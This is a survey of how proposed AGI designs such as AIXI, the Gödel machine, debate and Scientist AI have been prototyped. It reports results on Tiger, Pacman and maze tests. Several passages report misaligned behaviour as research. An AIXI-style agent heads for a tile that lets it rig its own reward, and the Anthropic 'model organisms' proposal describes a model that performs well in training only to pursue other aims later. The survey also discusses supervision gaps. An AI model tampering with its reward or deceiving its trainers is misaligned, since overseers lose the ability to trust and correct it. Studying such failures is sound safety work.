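# Prototyping proposed AGI architectures with existing machine learning and reasoning tools

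## What counts as a prototype of an AGI architecture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of ability that people have. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could learn a new trade, reason about an unfamiliar problem and cope with situations its makers never foresaw. Since the 1990s researchers have proposed many plans for building one, ranging from equations that no computer can evaluate to diagrams of interacting modules, and have turned parts of several plans into running software. How much anyone can learn about a plan from such software depends on how much of the plan it implements.

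### AGI, architecture, design, prototype

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and proposes comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties, including memory and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% on its scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, though newer models have since replaced both. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economically valuable work, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticizes for leaving open which tasks qualify.

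The disagreement intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither of them named a definition or a test, and researchers have never agreed on one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, found specialists split. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that language models became general once they had mastered language, even if they first used it clumsily. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and far less computing power. Agüera y Arcas is describing what a system can do, whereas Bach's objection concerns how it does it, which is a question of architecture.

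A system's architecture specifies which parts it has, how they connect and what passes between them. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, compare it to a car assembly line. The line requires the axle to go on before the wheels, but it stays the same whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts. Separate parts with clear boundaries also let engineers inspect each one, which is why *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends more work on them. What surrounds a part can also greatly affect performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% through the standard connecting software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

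A *design* is a proposed AGI architecture as its authors describe it, before anyone builds it. This report uses "architecture" somewhat loosely to cover all the proposals. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is an equation for the best possible choice of action. Debate is a procedure for training strong systems, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) lists it among approaches to AGI safety.

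A *prototype* is a working system that implements part of a design with tools that exist now. Building one requires decisions that the design does not settle. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) concede in *OpenCog Hyperon* that nobody could have implemented the AI designs sketched in Goertzel's books of the 1990s "without making a lot of other difficult decisions along the way". A *substitution* is something buildable that a builder uses in place of part of the design.

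### The tools

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Nobody shows it the right action, so it must use only its own past actions and their results to find behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Some agents also have a *world model*, which predicts the results of actions. They use it for *planning*, which means choosing actions by comparing their predicted results. Comparing every possible sequence of actions and observations soon becomes infeasible. With four possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 40 branches per step and about 10 quadrillion sequences over ten steps.

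Tree search samples possible futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) uses a version that follows a promising branch of the tree of possible futures, adds one new node at its end, and simulates the rest of the future from there with a simple rule for picking actions. It then updates the estimated value of every node along the path. It repeats this until time runs out and takes the action that looks best. Long plans remain risky because small prediction errors compound from step to step, which the survey *World Models* (2026) lists among the field's persistent problems.

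Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data. For example, a neural network can learn to predict a hidden part of a video from the rest. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned this way from internet video and then, with a small amount of robot data, became a world model for handling objects.

Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. A *pretrained model* is a large neural network, usually a language model, that a builder uses as a component after it has been trained on broad data. A *frozen model* is a pretrained model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change during the experiment.

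A *symbolic reasoner* is software that derives conclusions from explicit statements using stated rules, so a person can trace how it reached them. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar as its standard example. Soar keeps its rules in long-term memory, applies the one that best matches the current situation, and can write new rules for itself. The main weakness of symbolic reasoners is the difficulty of supplying enough statements. After looking into the rule-based AI of the 1970s and 1980s, Goertzel thought it absurd to write in by hand all the knowledge that human-like thinking requires.

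A proof checker only verifies that a formal proof is valid. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it line by line. Finding a proof is much harder. A search that tries every possible proof in order of size takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the proof it needs.

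### Four ways round a part that nobody can build

When part of a design cannot be built as described, the builder has four options: restrict it to a computable case, replace a guarantee with a test, use a pretrained model for it, or leave it out.

AIXI predicts the future by weighing every program that could have generated its experience so far, with shorter programs counting for more. No computer can finish this calculation. Veness and colleagues made a prototype possible by restricting AIXI's *model class*, the set of hypotheses about the world that an agent can represent. Each hypothesis in the restricted class predicts from a limited stretch of recent history. A computer can weigh the predictions of these hypotheses by the *posterior*, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence. However, the agent can never fully learn a regularity that no hypothesis in its class expresses.

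Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will bring higher utility than leaving the code alone. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible to obtain in practice, so their system changes itself and then runs the changed version on a set of programming tasks. A proof holds for every situation that its axioms cover, but extending a test result beyond the tested tasks requires an inference. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks will also be better at improving itself.

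Schmidhuber's machine finds candidate rewrites by searching systematically through programs that generate proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead uses a frozen, pretrained language model, which reads the records of the agent's earlier attempts, proposes the next change and writes the code for it. This saves the builder a great deal of work, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it also limits the prototype to roughly the ability of the language model.

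Omissions are the easiest of the four to miss, because nothing in a running system shows that a part was left out. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* plans its movements towards subgoals that the experimenters supply, but in the design behind it, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the system would work out its own subgoals. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that selects which of them produces the next version, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software.

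### Finding out what a part contributes

Suppose a team builds a household assistant from a frozen language model, a planner and a memory, and it completes 62 of 100 errands in simulated houses. That score means little without a comparison, so the team also runs a *baseline*, a simpler or rival system, on the same tasks. The baseline here is the language model without the planner or memory, choosing one step at a time, and it completes 45.

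The next step is to run *ablations*, which are reruns with one component removed to see what it contributed. The assistant completes 61 errands without the memory and 47 without the planner. If the differences are larger than chance would produce, the planner accounts for nearly all of the advantage and the memory for almost none.

The team has, however, spent months adjusting the assistant in those same houses. A *held-out test* uses tasks that played no part in building or selecting the system. In new houses, the assistant completes 49 errands and the bare model 44. Its lead has shrunk from 17 errands to 5, so most of the original gain probably came from fitting the assistant to familiar houses. Burnell and colleagues similarly want held-out tasks in any measurement of progress toward AGI, because a system that has already seen the answers may score well without any general ability.

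### Why build one

The most obvious reason to build a prototype is to find out whether a design works. According to Veness and colleagues, it was unclear until 2011 whether the theory of AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm, and their agent showed that it could. Disappointing results are harder to interpret. If one blueprint can be implemented in many ways, as de los Riscos and colleagues say, a failure may come from a substituted component rather than the design. Good results are also ambiguous when the prototype contains a strong pretrained model, since that model might have done as well by itself.

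People also build prototypes to learn early how a design might go wrong. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argued that theory cannot guarantee the safety of a system that learns, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. Even someone with the full source code could not predict that behaviour far ahead. They were responding to people who wanted to slow or stop AGI research until theory could provide such a guarantee. They concluded that researchers would have to build such systems and watch them, and thought this safe enough because an early AGI would start out ignorant and weak, like a baby.

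The argument about prediction still seems right. The reassurance is less convincing now, because a prototype that includes a modern language model starts with broad knowledge and the ability to write code. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and reported no harmful behaviour. They still warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify faults that its benchmark does not measure.

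*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, goes further and recommends deliberately producing the feared failures in small systems to study them. One example is a model that performs well in training only so that it can pursue some other aim after release. When the proposal appeared, its authors saw almost no strong evidence about such failures.

Some dangers concern systems that do not exist yet. A *capability gap* is the difference in ability between two systems, such as a judge and the system it judges, and designs like debate are meant for cases where the judge is weaker. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that the stronger the system, the harder it is to tell whether supervision has removed the unwanted behaviour. One workaround is "sandwiching", in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts then grade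 the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that developers could use better supervision to push systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. A safety prototype that improves supervision may therefore speed up the development of such systems.

### The seven designs

The designs in the table come from people who disagree about what current AI lacks. Hutter and Schmidhuber started from mathematical ideals, and Goertzel from theories of mind. Three Turing Award winners, LeCun, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, have drawn different conclusions about what to build next. Bengio proposes a predictor with no goals of its own, which could also vet an agent's proposed actions and block dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this use for non-agentic AI in general. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues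 proposed debate in 2018.

| Design | Central idea | Prototype | Main substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI (Hutter) | Weigh every computable hypothesis, favour the simple ones, and take the action with the highest expected reward | The agent of Veness and colleagues | A much smaller model class, with sampled tree search for planning |
| Gödel machine (Schmidhuber) | Rewrite any part of its own code after proving that the rewrite is useful | The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues | Benchmark tests instead of proofs |
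| Autonomous agent (LeCun) | Learn a world model by self-supervision and plan with it | V-JEPA 2 in its robot-control version | Subgoals from the experimenters instead of from the system |
| OaK (Sutton) | Learn skills, and models of where those skills lead, from continual experience | Small reinforcement-learning agents that learn skills and plan with them | Subtasks that researchers choose instead of ones the agent discovers |
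| Hyperon (Goertzel) | Let several kinds of reasoning and learning work on one shared store of knowledge | Systems that join a language model to a symbolic reasoner | A pretrained model for language and background knowledge |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it | Small models that learn to estimate the probabilities of hypotheses | A neural network's approximation instead of the exact posterior |
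| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | Two strong systems argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner | Debates between language models, with people or weaker models as judges | An artificial capability gap instead of a debater beyond human ability |

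## AIXI: approximating an optimal agent that cannot be computed

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a one-line definition of how an agent should act in an unknown world if computing power were unlimited. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of "universal AI" at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence that passes through human-level AGI and superintelligence. AIXI defines the best possible behaviour, but not how to approximate it on a real machine.

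### The formula

At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. AIXI looks $m$ steps ahead and picks the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_{t+m}\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the world. Given a list of actions, it prints the observations and rewards that such a world would return. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one.

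AIXI learns through the condition under the last sum. For any possible future, the sum includes only programs that print everything the agent has experienced so far, followed by that future. A program that gets a single past observation wrong is permanently excluded. The sum over the remaining programs is proportional to the probability of that future.

The square brackets contain the total reward along one possible future, and the alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ terms to their left represent planning. Each $\sum$ averages over what the world might do next, and each $\max$ selects the agent's best action given what it has observed by that point. The formula can therefore favour an action that earns no reward itself but yields information that improves later choices.

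The number of futures to compare makes AIXI far too slow to run, and the sum over programs makes it impossible to compute. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing the output in question. Turing's halting problem shows that no general method can identify all of those. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that the halting problem rules out good computable approximations of this sum, known as the mixture, as well as its exact value. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate would approach the right answer in the limit, but it could never determine how close the estimate was.

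Hutter also described AIXItl, a computable version with finite limits. It runs every program up to length $l$ for at most $t$ steps per decision, then acts on the output with the highest provable lower bound on reward. Like the Gödel machine, it relies on proofs. AIXItl is impractical to run even when programs are short. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, or about a dozen typed characters. A machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second and spent only one step on each program would need about 80,000 years per decision.

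### Replacing programs with context trees

Veness and colleagues split AIXI into learning (the sum over programs) and planning (the alternating maxima and averages), and found a substitute for each.

The agent learns from its whole experience, written as a string of bits. In the Tiger problem, worked through below, each cycle of action and response takes 11 bits: two for the action, two for the observation and seven for the reward. A hypothesis is now a small tree that predicts the next bit from the last few. For example, a tree might give the next bit a 10% chance of being 1 if the last bit was 1, a 30% chance if the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, and a 50% chance if both were 0. The agent learns these probabilities by counting the bits that followed each context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it estimates the chance that the next bit is 1 as $(b + \tfrac{1}{2})/(a + b + 1)$,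 so one zero and three ones give 0.7.

Simple trees start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. A code describes the shape of each tree, and a tree whose code is $n$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-n}$. If trees can use at most the last three bits, the example above has a five-bit code and starts at 1/32. A tree that uses no past bits has a one-bit code and starts at 1/2.

The remaining problem is the number of trees. On Tiger the agent could look back up to 96 bits, and the number of different trees of that depth has more than 10²⁸ digits. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, sums over all of them exactly, in time proportional to the depth. It keeps counts at every node of one large tree and works up from the leaves. At each node it averages two probabilities of the data. One is computed without using any older bits, and the other, which takes them into account,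 is the product of the probabilities from the two branches below. The result at the root equals the weighted sum over every tree. Veness and colleagues use a separate structure for each bit of observation and reward (nine on Tiger), so that the agent does not mix up different kinds of bit. The agent uses action bits only as context and does not predict them.

A short stretch of recent history limits what the agent can learn. Ninety-six bits cover between eight and nine cycles of Tiger, but fewer than four moves in the Pacman test, where a cycle takes 26 bits. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect such an agent to cope with real images or sound.

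### What the prediction bound promises

Veness and colleagues also prove how well a mixture of hypotheses predicts. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $w_\rho$ the prior weight of a hypothesis $\rho$. Take the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones and add them up over $n$ steps. The expected total is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\,\big[-\ln w_\rho + D_{1:n}(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\big]$$

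The first term is larger the less prior weight $\rho$ had at the start. For a prior weight of one in a thousand, it is 6.9. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of $\rho$ are from the truth over those $n$ steps. If $\rho$ is exactly right, the divergence is zero and the total error is at most 6.9 however long the agent runs, so the errors must approach zero. AIXI's class contains every computable environment, and for AIXI the bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 1,000 bits long, AIXI's total error is at most 693.

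The guarantee is much weaker when the class contains no good model. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the class's only hypothesis is a fair coin, the divergence grows by about 0.37 with each toss. After 10,000 tosses, the bound is about 3,700 and the actual total error is 3,200. The theorem still holds, but it allows the last prediction to be as bad as the first. It also implies that if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model.

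Context trees do reasonably well by this measure when the recent bits within the tree's depth determine the probabilities of the next bit, and those probabilities never change. The total error then grows only logarithmically with time, so the error per step falls towards zero. In other environments, the agent may be in the same position as the fair-coin believer.

### Replacing exact planning with tree search

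Planning uses the sampled tree search described in the previous section, with the context trees supplying the imagined observations and rewards. To balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly tried, the search adds a bonus of $C\sqrt{\ln T(h)/T(ha)}$ to each action's estimated value, where $T(h)$ is the number of visits to a situation and $T(ha)$ is the number of those visits in which it tried the action. The search also updates the context trees with each imagined observation on the way down a branch, then reverses the updates afterwards. Without these updates, an imagined observation could not change the agent's imagined beliefs, and gathering information would never look worthwhile.

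As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge on the exact values for the model. In practice, limited computing power let the prototype look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem, and few exploratory actions bring a benefit that soon. AIXI needs no separate rule to make it explore, but the prototype did, so Veness and colleagues made it act at random some of the time, a third substitution that is easy to overlook. On Tiger, it acted at random on 99% of cycles at first and on about 8% after 25,000 cycles.

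### The Tiger problem

A tiger is behind one of two doors, and a pot of gold is behind the other. In each cycle the agent can open a door or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and meeting the tiger gives −100.

Without any information, opening a door is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one report that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

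0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so the agent should listen again. If the second report agrees with the first, the probability that both are right is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The door is now worth

0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 ≈ +6.7

If the reports disagree, they cancel out and the agent is as uncertain as when it began. Listening until one side leads by two reports takes 2.7 listens on average and earns about 1.08 points per cycle, counting the penalty for listening. Waiting for a lead of three is safer but slower, and earns about 0.98.

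The prototype starts without any of these rules. It has to learn from strings of bits that listening gives imperfect information and that the doors differ. After 25,000 cycles of experience, with 25,000 simulated futures and 10.6 seconds for each decision, it averaged 1.12 points per cycle over a 5,000-cycle test. The test includes only about 1,400 door openings, so chance differences in how often the agent met a tiger easily account for the gap between 1.12 and the optimal average of 1.08. The agent had in effect found the best policy, though at that speed the test takes more than 14 hours.

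### How the prototype performed

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one large one. The small ones include mazes whose cells look alike, noughts and crosses against a random player, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock after winning with it, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The agent first learned with random exploration, then played 5,000 cycles without it. The table shows how much experience and computation it needed to play optimally or nearly so.

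| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Reward per cycle with tree search | Reward per cycle with one-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
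| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last column shows results with a simpler planner in place of the tree search. This planner, called one-step rollouts, tries each possible first action many times, follows it with random actions, and compares the average totals. It did almost as well as the tree search on most of the problems. Veness and colleagues suggest that their modest test problems depended more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The rewards in ordinary Tiger support this. An agent that compared only the expected next reward, −1 for listening against −45, −6.5 or +6.7 for opening a door, would make the right choice every time.

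The best evidence in the experiments that the planning half of AIXI contributed anything comes from a single problem, Extended Tiger. The agent begins in a chair and must stand up before it can open a door, but it can listen only while seated. The gold is worth 30 and the tiger −100, so standing up is worthwhile only if the agent then opens the right door. In a one-step rollout the actions after standing are random, and opening a random door is worth (30 − 100)/2 = −35 on average, so standing up looks like a mistake however certain the agent is about where the tiger is. The one-step agent scored −0.97, close to the −1 per cycle it would get by listening forever, which is probably what it did. Tree search gradually steers its simulations towards the better door, so it can find that standing up is worthwhile.

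Veness and colleagues compared the AIXI agent with two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree groups past situations into states and splits a group when a statistical test shows that its members lead to different rewards. Active-LZ predicts with a method derived from file compression and provably reaches optimal behaviour in the long run in environments with limited memory. The AIXI agent matched or beat both on every small problem. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run noughts and crosses because it must list all 19,683 possible observations on every cycle. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs. Its results are somewhat uncertain because no reference implementation was available, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own.

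They also chose the AIXI agent's memory, planning horizon and exploration schedule separately for each problem. This is ordinary practice, but it means people did some of the adapting that one would want a general agent to do itself.

The large problem was Pacman, in which the agent moves through a 17×17 maze with four ghosts and does not know the layout. It receives 16 bits per move about nearby walls, food and ghosts, and the game has about 10⁶⁰ underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. This may have been because it remembered fewer than four moves and planned only four ahead, so it could not tell one direction from the other. Nobody knows the best policy for this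 game, and Veness and colleagues did not run the rival algorithms on it, so the results show steady learning but not how good the final play was.

### Flaws in the ideal, and experiments on them

AIXI's optimality turned out to be narrower than it first appeared. The prediction bound covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent can predict their results perfectly and still be wrong about the actions it avoids. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", which gives high weight to worlds where the agent will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. The agent keeps to the routine and so never collects the evidence that would refute this belief. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample to the claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any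 environment to which its prior gives some weight.

Several researchers proposed variants of AIXI that explore more, but for years they only had theorems about them. In 2017 Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested a number of these variants in mazes on a 10×10 grid. One tile gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and each collision with a wall a penalty of 10, and the agent perceives only which adjacent tiles are walls. The planner looked six steps ahead with 600 simulations per decision, and each result is an average over 50 runs.

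They first found that the choice of model class affects how much the agent explores. A mixture over every possible maze was infeasible, since even a 6×6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion layouts, so they built two smaller classes. In the narrow class, the agent knows the maze and is unsure only which tile holds the dispenser. In the broad class, it is unsure about every tile separately. An AIXI-style agent with the narrow class stopped exploring once it found the dispenser, because the probability of every other hypothesis dropped to zero. With the broad class, it explored much more of the maze.

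Accounts conflict on how the broad class affected reward. Aslanides and colleagues write that the agent performed significantly better with it. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis presenting the browser-based software behind these experiments, reports that the agent earned less because it kept looking for more dispensers in a maze that had only one. The thesis gives the more natural explanation for this maze, although wider exploration could also help an agent find the dispenser in the first place. Either way, the same planner behaved quite differently with a different set of hypotheses, so results from one model class are weak evidence about AIXI with all programs.

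A Thompson sampling agent picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. It provably comes to act optimally on average in general environments, which AIXI does not, but it did worse than the AIXI-style agent in the mazes. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons. Under the narrow class, every hypothesis tells the agent to walk to one particular tile and wait there, which is a slow way to search. And if that tile is more than six steps away, it lies beyond the planning horizon and the agent does nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per decision and a ten-step horizon, because Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis at a time and so needs less computation. The prototype had neither the unlimited time nor the exact planning that the optimality guarantee assumes.

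Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward also behaved differently despite having similar definitions. One type seeks observations to which its model assigns low probability. A tile that emits random noise always produces such observations, and these agents stopped exploring to watch it. Another type values only observations that change its posterior. Noise does not change it, and this type explored more than 90% of the maze.

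Aslanides also demonstrated a failure that follows from AIXI's objective. One maze contained a tile that let the agent alter its own perceptions so that every later reward was the maximum. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile and afterwards had no reason to do anything useful. It was following its objective correctly, since AIXI maximizes the reward signal, not what the designers meant the signal to represent. The experiment is an early example of studying a feared behaviour in a small system.

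Other researchers extended the model class. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) traces a series of extensions to richer kinds of hypothesis and names Φ-AIXI-CTW (2022) as the best approximation at that time. Φ-AIXI-CTW describes history through logical features instead of raw recent bits, but it selects the features once at the start. The 2023 work lets the agent add new features while it runs.

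### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, removes AIXI's exhaustive search. It learns models of its environment and its own behaviour, uses both to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Cole Wyeth noted in 2025 that the original proof of its long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) repaired the proof for a version that takes a random action a small fraction of the time. Their experiments do not include Self-AIXI.

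Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI) goes a step further and has no model of the environment. It predicts only the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a fixed set of levels. For each possible action, it computes the expected return under its mixture of predictors, and it takes the action for which this is highest. An action's return is unknown until $H$ steps have passed, so AIQI inserts returns into its record only at every $N$th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and keeps $N$ separate predictors so that one is ready at each step.

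Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. The main condition is that its class of predictors includes the true one. This is hard to satisfy because AIQI's returns depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictors. The known solution relies on a reflective oracle, an idealized device for handling this kind of self-reference.

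AIQI also has a proven weakness that AIXI does not have. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 if the agent makes the same correct choice several times in a row, and 0.2 if it starts with any other choice. If AIQI learns by watching someone who starts correctly but follows through only one time in ten, starting correctly appears to have an expected reward of 0.1, so AIQI learns to avoid it. AIXI learns how the environment works, so it can predict that following through would give a reward of 1.

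Kim and Lee ran a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees as its predictors. They compared it with the 2011 design on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, using eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW earned more reward for a given amount of computing time on all three, because it does no tree search. However, to keep running times manageable, they cut the older agent's simulations, from 500 to 40 on the grid, and they note that it can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computing. AIQI-CTW also ran with $N$ equal to $H$, but the optimality proof needs a larger $N$, so the proof does not cover the agent they tested. None of the three problems demands much planning, and the comparison left out Extended Tiger, where planning ahead was decisive in 2011.

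Noah (2026) has since rebuilt both agents independently and reports, in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, that AIQI-CTW runs 5 to 10 times faster than the same library's version of the 2011 agent. That version is 70 to 140 times faster than the Python implementation from which Kim and Lee took theirs. These results support Kim and Lee's claim about speed. Speed tests cannot show whether AIQI-CTW also learns as well as the older agent on harder problems.

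Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the ideal mixture, which would allow a far richer model class than context trees. Work on its risks has so far been theoretical. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a learned predictor can stay close to the ideal on average and still do much worse on individual tasks. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the analysis to agents that act. An agent's choices determine which predictions it relies on, and a planner tends to choose the branches where its model is too optimistic.

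Suwandi proves that the learned predictor's extra error can reach the order of $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$, where $\eta$ is its average excess error in training and $\kappa$ measures how much more often a situation arises for the agent than in the training data. The ideal mixture's error bound grows in proportion to $K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, but this penalty doubles with each additional bit. For a 20-bit environment, the ideal bound is about 14, while the factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ multiplying the training error is about a million. This is a worst case, but infinitely many environments attain it. The theorem applies to any predictor with a given training error, and Suwandi tests no particular network.

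Suwandi's analysis was partly prompted by Golden Handcuffs, an agent that Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026. It combines a universal mixture with deliberately pessimistic predictions and an override that passes control to a mentor depending on how much reward the agent expects. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent is capable and can avoid specified bad events. Suwandi notes that Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations to future work, so the agent is defined only mathematically.

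## The Gödel machine: replacing proofs of improvement with tests

AIXI never changes its own program. Its computable relative AIXItl searches for proofs but never changes the proof searcher Hutter wrote. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, can rewrite its proof searcher along with the rest of its software. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

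### How the machine decides to change itself

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver works on whatever task the machine faces, and it can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The searcher looks for improvements to both programs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. Typically the utility is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

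$$u = E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

Here $t$ is the present moment, $T$ is the end of the machine's life, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the average over the environment's possible responses. Computing uses up part of the machine's life, so a slow improvement can be worth less than a quick one.

The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine and a proof about that program. The proof must end in the target theorem, which is that running the program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the searcher has such a proof, the machine runs the program.

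Before a Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that switching now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. The utility of leaving it alone includes the value of possibly finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to take every later alternative into account. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, so it cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This guarantee is relative to the axioms, and if they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can still lead to a bad rewrite.

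The same rule covers the machine's goals, so it can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. It can also delete its own searcher, for example if the best policy is to press a lever forever as fast as possible.

### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some target theorems are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, a short proof may show that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it. The machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly.

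Finding less obvious proofs takes a very long time. The searcher tests short proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the program that writes the needed proof is 15 instructions long. That program gets about $10^{-15}$ of the time, so a proof it could write in one second would appear only after about 30 million years. Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, which here is $10^{15}$. The machine may be able to speed up its searcher, but it first has to find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

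Moreover, the facts that determine whether a change helps often can't be written as axioms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent built on a language model. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks it is given, and a tool that suits one agent may confuse another.

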